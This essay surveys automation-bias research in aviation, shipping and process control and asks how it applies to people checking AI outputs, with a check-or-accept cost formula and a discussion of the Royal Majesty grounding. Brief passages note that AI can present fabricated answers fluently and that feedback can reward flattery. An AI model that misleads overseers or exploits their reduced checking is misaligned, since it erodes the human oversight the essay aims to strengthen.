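# Automation bias in aviation and process control as a model for people checking AI explanations

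## What automation bias is and why it matters for checking AI

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a warning display indicates a fire, even though the engine's gauges read normal. Similarly, a medical student might accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI that also gives fluent reasons for it. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised students' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Researchers have studied the pilot's error since the 1990s and tried many remedies, but there is much less research on the student's. If the two errors are fundamentally the same, people who check AI outputs could draw on the older work.

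### The term and the errors it covers

The term "automation bias" goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on cockpit automation for NASA's Ames Research Center. Designers had put automated aids into aircraft to reduce human error, but Skitka warned in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that the aids might also create "new types of, and different opportunities for, human errors". In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed those errors to pilots who used automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for watchful searching and thinking of their own. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because the aids are usually right. It fails when the aid is wrong and the person has stopped checking other information.

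In this literature, a decision aid is any system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person still makes the decision. Raw data are any information the person can use to check the aid without relying on it, such as gauges or source documents.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a cockpit or plant aid | Example with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Following an aid's wrong advice without checking it or against contrary evidence | Shutting down a healthy engine on a false fire warning | Approving a false answer that a quick search would refute |
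| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | Overlooking a gauge in its red zone because no alert sounded | Passing a false sentence because an AI fact-checker left it unmarked |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant | Reading the tank levels once a shift because the alarms usually work | Opening one in fifty of the court cases an AI cites in a legal brief |
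| Over-reliance | Accepting an aid's wrong output | Flying a wrong route that the navigation computer proposes | Accepting AI-written code that contains a security hole |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring an aid's output when it is right | Silencing a genuine alarm after a run of false ones | Overruling a correct AI diagnosis |

Unlike the other entries, complacency can go on for years without an error. The operator who reads the tank levels once a shift is complacent even on days when the alarms work, but only an observer who records where the operator looks would know. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

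AI researchers prefer the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the pair to "misuse" and "disuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation, and insist that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. One of Skitka's experiments shows why the distinction matters. Participants underestimated their aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, but they still missed far more of the events it failed to flag than people who had no aid.

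Over-reliance is harder to measure than its definitions suggest, because a person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may have been misled by it or may have found the question hard and would have got it wrong alone. The strictest test therefore looks only at items where the aid is wrong and compares people's scores with the unaided baseline, which is how well comparable people do on those items without the aid. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two candidate answers scored 17.4 percentage points above the unaided baseline when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 5.3 points above, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper calls this over-reliance and reports that participants adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. The result does not meet the strictest test, however, because although the AI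 helped people little on those items, they did no worse than they would have alone.

### Who checks AI outputs, and why anyone relies on them

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI's output is right or acceptable. Some overseers rate a language model's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of shaping the model's behaviour in which the developer trains it to give answers like those rated highly. A rater's mistake therefore affects more than the answer being rated. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading information and flattery.

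Other overseers check facts. Jain and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, asked people to rate single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model, as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or in no need of a source. A third group approves or rejects an AI's recommendations, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis. Like a pilot with a warning display, all of these people are judging a system that they know is usually, but not always, right, a position that *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes.

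People can still improve on an AI's judgments when the AI is more accurate overall. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater matched the reference labels on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, against 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small but real gain. Under this arrangement, however, people see mainly the cases where the AI's advice is worst. If they rely on that advice, there is no longer a reason to ask them, which is also the concern in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

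Lawmakers also rely on human overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while those systems are in use, and it mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers interpret its output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" that they may come to depend on it too much or without thinking. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the rule disproportionate. The article does not require either person to look at the evidence before seeing the system's conclusion. If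 both start from the machine's match, they do not quite provide an independent cross-check, which is a second judgement reached without seeing or being influenced by the first.

These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law, listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the article only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

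Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Their definition appears in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They write that in aviation and monitoring tasks, the bias leads people to overlook what an automated system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. They also find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and judge that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

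The same authors are more tentative about remedies. They draw on work outside AI to suggest making people more accountable for their decisions and designing systems that keep users mentally engaged. For AI, they add "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its own staff for over-reliance. Most of these are proposals, but the authors also cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted common shortcuts, such as settling on the first suggestion.

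### What would have to be true for the comparison to hold

Bengio and colleagues place the aviation findings and the AI findings side by side, and it is natural to reason from one to the other. The same error appears in both settings; so its causes may be shared; so remedies from the first may work in the second. This is an inference and not a finding. For it to go through, at least the following would have to be true:

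1. People follow a wrong AI for much the same reasons that they follow a wrong cockpit aid.
2. The overseer of an AI has raw data comparable to a pilot's gauges.
3. The remedies work in the setting they come from.

The annotation experiment gives the condition about causes some support, since people use mental shortcuts to save effort. The explanations raise doubt about it because a language model, unlike a fire light, gives arguments, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that it can state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as fact. Someone who reads a bad argument closely and finds it convincing has weighed the information and reached the wrong conclusion, rather than skipping that step in any obvious way. Telling such a person to pay more attention might do nothing, or might even make the argument more likely to convince them.

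Expertise may also protect against some causes of automation bias more than others. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to the advice more. One experiment does not overturn a review, but this one suggests that knowing the subject may help more against a bad argument than against a false alarm.

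Skitka's participants should have found it easy to check the aid against raw data. She told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate, and the gauges were on the same screen. A fact-checker, by contrast, has to search for evidence, which takes time and may turn up sources that disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, in which case there is no equivalent of a gauge to check it against. The AI's explanation can't serve as one because it comes from the same system as the answer, so comparing the two is not an independent check.

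The same review states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots, telling participants that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. If these findings hold generally, aviation offers fewer remedies than one would hope. The comparison would still be useful, because remedies that failed in aviation could also fail for people checking AI. A law that asks overseers to "remain aware" of their bias relies on a kind of remedy with a poor record.

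### What each kind of study can show

Accident reports describe trained people in real danger, which no experiment can reproduce. But investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. Flights on which a crew recognized a false warning and ignored it leave little record, so accident reports can show that the error happens and how it unfolds, but not how often. Collections of AI failures have the same limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that reports involving over-reliance had increased as AI spread, but more use and more reporting would produce an increase even if people were checking as carefully as ever.

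Simulator experiments provide the missing comparison, because the researcher decides when the aid fails and can give a second group no aid. In Skitka's experiment, half of the 80 students had an aid that failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid caused these omissions but still improved performance over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. One limit of the experiment is that it had no unaided baseline for commission errors, because people without an aid can't follow its false instructions. Another is that the aid failed twelve times in little more than an hour, six by missing an event and six by giving a false instruction. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit.

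Online experiments with AI can apply the strict test to commission errors too, because a question has a right answer whether or not an AI has offered a wrong one. They are also cheap enough to include many people. Jain and colleagues had 475 in their unaided baseline alone. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each worked for an hour or two with little at stake. Short experiments like this do not test how an experienced overseer behaves after watching the same AI be right for six months. That overseer's position is probably closer to an airline pilot's.

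## Theories of why people follow a wrong aid

An overseer who has watched an AI be right for six months may stop checking it to save effort, because they believe the AI knows better, or because the decision no longer feels like their own. Mosier and Skitka proposed these three causes in 1996 to explain why people follow faulty automated aids. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, includes them in a wider theory that also covers people who ignore good aids. The causes call for different remedies. A reminder to check may help someone who is saving effort, but it does little for someone who thinks the machine is the better judge.

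### Effort, authority and responsibility

Psychologists sometimes describe people as "cognitive misers", who put no more mental effort into a decision than they have to. Relying on an aid's answer takes less effort than working one out. At the extreme, people adopt the answer at once, but they may also just give it more weight than it deserves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which many pilots who received a poor route from an automated planner explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no suggestion.

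If people follow aids to save effort, they should rely less on an aid whose answer appears after they have already decided. Dzindolet and colleagues compared experiments that varied when the answer appeared. In each, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, an automated "contrast detector" gave its verdict before the student answered. Students were more likely to err when the detector was wrong (probability 0.27) than when it was right (0.13), and this held whether the detector was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In the other experiments, the verdict came after the student answered. At the end, students chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were,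 81% chose their own.

The comparison is loose because one experiment measured errors on each photograph, while the others measured a single choice about coupons. There was also no unaided baseline.

According to the authority hypothesis, people make the same errors because they believe the machine is the better judge, and they do seem to start with that belief. Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that an automated aid would help them with the photographs, and told others that they would see a previous participant's answers. Both groups knew that their helper was imperfect. Before starting, students expected the machine to make about 14 errors in 200 and the human about 46.

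According to Dzindolet and colleagues, whether people rely on an aid should depend on how good they think it is compared with themselves. This would explain how the same person can follow a mediocre aid on a hard task and ignore an excellent one on a task that feels easy. People also tend to overrate their own ability, which reduces the effect of their high opinion of machines.

Belief in the machine's superiority can't be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid, yet on average they followed about four of its six false instructions. It is also unclear whether people's stated trust reveals much about what they will do. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites studies in which stated trust predicted well how often people used a tool. But *The Relationship Between Trust, Control,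 and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) still describes the match between stated trust and actual use as unclear.

The responsibility hypothesis comes from research on groups. People often work less hard in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Mosier and Skitka suggested that a person paired with a machine may do the same. Dzindolet and colleagues explain how this could happen by adapting a theory of motivation, which holds that people make an effort when they think it is necessary, expect the group's success to bring a good outcome, and consider that outcome worth the effort. A machine that seems superior makes the person's own effort look unnecessary, so the authority and responsibility hypotheses overlap. People are also less likely to consider the outcome worth the effort when they are tired, bored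 or have other tasks to do.

Skitka's data fit both hypotheses. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission and commission, but so did students who said the aid made them more accurate. The correlations for the two beliefs ranged from 0.44 to 0.66, too similar to show which belief mattered. Students answered these questions after the task, so those who had simply followed the aid might have been trying to justify it.

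High stakes evidently do not rule out over-reliance on machines, although people with a great deal to lose should rely on them less if motivation matters this much. Dzindolet and colleagues speculated that over-reliance "may not exist at all" in combat, and they mentioned Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems. Two years after they wrote this, crews of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq acted on their system's threat classifications and hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that the operators had already noticed that the system was unreliable.

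### The attention model

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model in which trust, workload and experience all affect performance through attention. In outline, it works like this:

1. Some people are more disposed than others to check too little, and some systems encourage this more than others. Parasuraman and Manzey call the disposition "complacency potential". A favourable attitude to technology raises it, and so does a system that works reliably and consistently.
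2. When other tasks compete for the person's attention, the disposition affects behaviour. The person looks at the raw data less often, or looks at them without taking them in.
3. The person's picture of what is going on, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness, becomes incomplete or out of date.
4. As long as the aid is right, the person pays no price for this, and the lack of consequences strengthens the disposition.
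5. When the aid is wrong, the person misses a problem or follows bad advice. If the person notices the error, the disposition weakens.

The strengthening in step 4 happens on every uneventful day, but the correction in step 5 can happen only after somebody notices a failure. People who use a very reliable aid should therefore be among the least prepared for its failures.

Competing tasks seem to make automation bias worse without being necessary for it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a series of flight-simulation experiments in which participants over-relied on an automated monitor when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting electrocardiograms and looking for cancer on scans. Many AI overseers only read and judge outputs, so they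 may still be prone to automation bias.

The evidence on step 5 is mixed. Some people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms them, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. But Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants running a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure.

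Parasuraman and Manzey, as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, describe complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". In the model, then, trust makes a person more likely to stop looking, and the failure to look produces the error. The same review found more bias with aids that recommend a specific action than with aids that only support analysis, and more when users aren't told the aid's confidence in each case.

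### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and decided that the gauges were wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey separate these possibilities, which Jovchevski and colleagues later named "weak" and "strong" automation bias. In the weak form, the person does not consult contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and see the strong form as deference, in which the person puts the machine's output above everything else.

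Skitka tested which of the two produces commission errors. She gave students written scenarios that put the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, so that nobody could overlook the gauges. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Seventy students each made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different figures for how reliable each source was. In one choice, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. Another 69 students made similar choices about an overheating car, and 61 about a nuclear reactor.

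The average scores were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges). In the aircraft scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to look at the contrary information, since they did not discount it once they had seen it.

There are reasons for doubt, however. The averages hide a lot of variation. In the aircraft scenario, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Skitka also told the students exactly how reliable each source was, which removed much of the uncertainty that might lead to misplaced trust. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka's group, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed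 a computer against easily accessible data, but mattered much less when the data took effort to obtain. Perhaps both explanations are right, with discounting more important when the evidence is in plain view and failure to look more important when it is not.

The scenarios also revealed a preference for action. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). Some apparent deference to a cockpit alarm may therefore be caution. Caution is less likely to explain why someone approves an AI's false answer, since approval usually requires no further action.

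### When it is rational not to check

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design. The passage is reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

They argue that because an operator can't watch every instrument at once, each look at a system that almost never fails takes time away from one more likely to fail. A sensible operator therefore looks at the reliable system rarely. Even an operator who looks exactly as often as the odds justify will miss some failures that occur between looks, so a missed failure doesn't show that the operator monitored poorly. Alberdi and colleagues report a similar view from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that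 operators know their aid is imperfect and choose to depend on it anyway, to save their mental resources for other work.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that an aid can also cause errors in people who do not rely on it. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Some readers made more errors on some cases with the software than without it, and this could happen even when they said they distrusted it. One possible reason is that readers must examine and dismiss every false mark, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Another is that a reader who would normally recall a patient over a borderline feature waits to see whether the software marks it. If the first mechanism carries over to AI explanations, a long explanation could do harm just by taking time to read, even if the reader doesn't believe it.

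Researchers can meet Moray and Inagaki's objection by calculating how often an operator should check and comparing that with how often the operator does. Bagheri and Jamieson did this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, using a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They scored each way of dividing attention between the tasks and looked for the best one. Applying this standard to data from earlier experiments, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, the participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson judged that complacency could not explain this pattern.

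The best strategy in their model was also the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with Moray and Inagaki's point that a more reliable system should be checked less often. The best strategy must depend partly on the penalties the researcher assigns to checking and to missing a failure, so anyone who accuses an operator of complacency ought to state those penalties. Experiments with simulated process plants have since recorded people's individual checks, which can be compared more directly with the best strategy.

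### The check-or-accept calculation

For a single output, the costs are easy to write down. Let *p* be the aid's reliability as the overseer believes it to be, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. An overseer who accepts the output unchecked expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. An overseer who checks pays *c* and still suffers from the errors that the check misses, for an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the better choice when

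(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *d* = 0.9, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15. An overseer who believes the aid is right 73% of the time should check it, because 0.27 × 0.9 × 100 = 24.3, which is more than 15. An overseer who believes it is right 88% of the time should not, because 0.12 × 0.9 × 100 = 10.8, which is less than 15. Checking is worthwhile only if the overseer believes the aid is right less than about 83% of the time.

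Each of the three proposed causes affects a different part of the formula. Believing the machine has superior ability raises *p*. Mental effort is part of *c*, which grows with fatigue and competing tasks. Sharing responsibility with the machine lowers *L*, or at least the part of it that the overseer expects to bear. The formula also shows why Moray and Inagaki's objection applies more strongly to student experiments than to flight crews. For undergraduates who get course credit however well they perform, *L* is close to zero, so even glancing at a gauge may not be worth the effort.

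An explanation can change *p*, *c* and *d*. Suppose the AI is right 73% of the time, but its fluent explanations raise the overseer's estimate to 88%. The overseer stops checking and loses an average of 27 per output. Checking would have reduced the average loss to 17.7, including the effort of checking. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish appraisal errors, in which someone misjudges the options, from action errors, in which someone knowingly picks the worse one. This would be an appraisal error, because the overseer reasoned correctly from a wrong belief. If the explanations were convincing only when the answers were right, the higher estimate would be justified in those cases, and skipping the check would save effort at no loss.

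An explanation may also make checking easier, for instance by pointing to the exact passage in a source document that answers the question. If *c* falls from 15 to 10, checking is worthwhile even at a believed reliability of 88%, because 10.8 is more than 10. Experimenters have tested this idea with mazes, which let them vary how hard the AI's answer was to check.

The effect on *d* is more troubling. Suppose the explanation cites only the passage that supports the wrong answer, and the overseer reads that passage and stops. This check is less likely to find the error. If *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the AI is right 73% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only 13.5 and costs 15. An overseer who doesn't notice the change will keep checking and lose an average of 28.5 per output, slightly more than someone who never checks.

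The formula leaves out the chance that a check will lead an overseer to reject a right answer, so these figures overstate the value of checking. Hardly anyone calculates in this way while working, so the formula is better as a standard for judging behaviour than as a description of how overseers think.

### Predictions for explanations of wrong answers

The theories of Mosier and Skitka and of Parasuraman and Manzey have implications for machines that give reasons for their answers, although neither pair was writing about such machines. The implications are below, along with results that would count against them.

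| Theory | What the explanation does | Prediction when the answer is wrong | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Gives the overseer a reason to stop early, or makes the error quicker to find | More acceptance if the sources are slow to consult, less if the explanation makes checking easy | Overseers consult the sources as much as before but accept more wrong answers |
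| Superior ability | Makes the AI seem more competent | More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, especially by people unsure of their own judgment | Acceptance rises although overseers' estimates of the AI's accuracy do not |
| Shared responsibility | Makes the overseer's own work seem unnecessary | Less acceptance when the overseer has to answer for the result | Accountability makes no difference |
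| Attention model | Draws attention away from the raw data | More acceptance under competing tasks and after a long run of right answers | The harm is just as large on a single task, at the first wrong answer |
| Rational monitoring | Changes *p*, *d* or *c* | Checking rises with the stakes and falls with its cost | Overseers skip cheap checks even when errors are expensive |

None of the three original causes explains why an overseer would read a bad argument closely and still believe it, and this is the case in which *d* falls. If this case is common, we would expect people who see explanations to check at least as much as people who do not, but to catch fewer errors. We would then expect evidence from outside the explanation to help them more than holding them accountable would.

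The harm that Khanna and colleagues found from explanations of wrong answers is consistent with more than one of these theories. The explanations may have made the AI seem more competent, or students may have found the arguments themselves convincing. An experiment could help separate these effects by comparing a detailed argument for a wrong answer with an equally long explanation that gives no real reasons. The two might do similar harm if explanations work mainly by making the AI look competent, but the detailed one should do more if the argument itself misleads people. Recording which sources people opened would also help, because a final answer doesn't show whether someone looked at the contrary evidence.

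## Accident reports and observation of airline flights

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. They had been navigating by satellite but had several other ways to check the ship's position. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), set out what most of these would have shown, so the grounding is an unusually well-documented case of people neglecting raw data.

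### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver, and a map on the bridge displayed its progress. The error developed in these steps:

1. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship off its route.
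2. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters. It was in the chart room, behind the main bridge console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm.
3. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marker. The autopilot went on steering by the estimated positions, and the map looked the same as before.
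4. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for the rest of the voyage, while the map showed it within 200 metres of its route.
5. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship hit a shoal. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, and the officers had come to depend on it. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

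The officers' manual check had the same flaw. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they used coordinates from the GPS receiver, and the NTSB concluded that the plotting "in no way verified" the GPS data. A person who checks an AI's answer only against the AI's own explanation makes a similar mistake.

Other sources did not depend on the GPS receiver:

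| Source | What it would have shown | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a receiver that uses radio stations on land | The ship's true position | The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 |
| Radar at a range of 12 miles | Nantucket Island | The second officer had reduced the range to 6 miles |
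| Buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane | That the ship was not in the lane | The chief officer saw another object on radar, probably a different buoy, and assumed it was the right one |
| Next buoy in the lane | The same, by its absence | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports and did nothing |

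The second officer explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". This is close to strong automation bias, since he knew he had not seen the buoy. The officers' failure to notice the letters on the GPS receiver before the grounding is an example of the weak form. All of them knew what the letters meant.

After an accident, people don't always remember accurately what they did. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship must have been roughly 15 miles off its route, and the NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty, so it is hard to see how he could have got that result.

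The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed a second source. This fits the attention model, in which people become less inclined to check with each uneventful day. But the accident also fits Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the warning was a one-second chirp in another room, which was easy to miss.

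The report can't establish whether the officers would have navigated better without the automation, because it doesn't compare them with a similar crew who sailed without automation. No one investigated the many voyages on which the officers trusted the GPS and arrived safely, either.

### Over-reliance in aviation accidents

The NTSB had earlier blamed over-reliance for an aviation accident. In February 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed too fast and too far along a runway at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York and ended up in a tidal waterway. The NTSB named the crew's over-reliance on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the crew for continuing the landing and for disregarding procedures for monitoring airspeed. The autothrottle had malfunctioned repeatedly in the recent past, so a long run of good performance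 can't explain this crew's over-reliance, though it may explain the over-reliance on the Royal Majesty.

In the Royal Majesty report, the NTSB drew another parallel, with a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off in Michigan in 1987. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system to alert them to wrongly set flaps, instead of checking the flaps themselves. In 1980, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had called this pattern "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to use a backup alarm as their main source of information and so no longer have a backup.

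### The dispute over complacency

Investigators and pilots have often called this kind of behaviour complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports, has used the term since the system began in the 1970s. Its coding manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that all is well. In 1981 Wiener reported a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half of whom considered complacency a leading factor in accidents. Ken Funk and colleagues ranked it among the top five contributing factors in a 1999 analysis of problems with cockpit automation.

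Incident reports are evidence of what pilots and analysts believed, which may differ from what caused the incidents. Like accident reports, they leave out uneventful flights.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004, arguing that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday label that seems to explain an event but only renames it. An investigator might say that a crew failed to check their instruments because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the failure to check, the explanation is circular and no finding could refute it. The label is easy to apply in hindsight, because the investigator already knows which instrument mattered. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized the term "situation awareness" on similar grounds. Practitioners have since been accused in court cases of having "lost" it.

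Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They also argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. This would answer the charge of circularity, because someone could then score badly on the measure and still perform well. The defence covers complacency only to the extent that it can be measured in the same way.

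The dispute continues. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cited the 2004 critique as evidence that the field relies on invalid concepts. A reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), accuses them of cherry-picking and says the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" the critique.

The 2008 reply is more convincing for laboratory research than for accident reports. In a laboratory, researchers can record how often people look at a gauge and compare that with how often they should. Nobody recorded where the Royal Majesty's officers looked, so calling them complacent would add little to the finding that they did not check. In its findings, the NTSB cited over-reliance and inadequate monitoring instead.

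### Lapses on ordinary flights

Learning how crews behave when nothing goes wrong requires watching them fly. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a NASA study in which Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from a spare cockpit seat. He recorded every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however minor. The researchers called these "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible in the circumstances.

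| Type of procedure | Deviations | Caught and corrected | Most common deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (5.6%) | Making a required callout late or not at all (211) |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 (14.4%) | Using a checklist to do a task, when it was meant for verifying the task afterwards (48) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35.4%) | Setting aircraft systems wrongly (62) |
| All | 899 | 161 (17.9%) | |

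Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Because each flight involves so many actions, Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. They were more worried by how few deviations anyone caught. For example, when a pilot skipped a required verification, somebody corrected it in only one of 113 cases.

The clearest sign that pilots relied on an aid was a late or missing altitude callout. Pilots must make this callout 1,000 feet before reaching their assigned altitude, and an automatic chime sounds at about the same point. The callout is supposed to come first, as a separate check, but in 137 cases pilots made it only after the chime or left it out. Dismukes and Berman estimated that this happened about a third of the time. A late or missing callout usually does no harm, but if the crew has set the automation wrongly, the chime may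 not sound and the aircraft may not level off.

Dismukes and Berman suggested several reasons why these defences fail:

- **Practice makes checking automatic.** Pilots who have found a switch in the right position thousands of times may look at it and "see" the expected setting even when it is wrong. They may also confuse a memory of setting it on an earlier flight with having set it on this one.
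- **Other tasks compete for attention.** Radio calls interrupt checklists, and pressure to leave on time encourages crews to rush.
- **Careless checking rarely has consequences.** A pilot who handles the controls badly feels it at once, but one who skips a check usually gets no feedback, so bad habits can develop unnoticed.
- **Correcting a colleague can be awkward.** When captains were monitoring, they caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations. First officers caught only 12.1%, perhaps because they noticed less, or because they were reluctant to challenge a captain.

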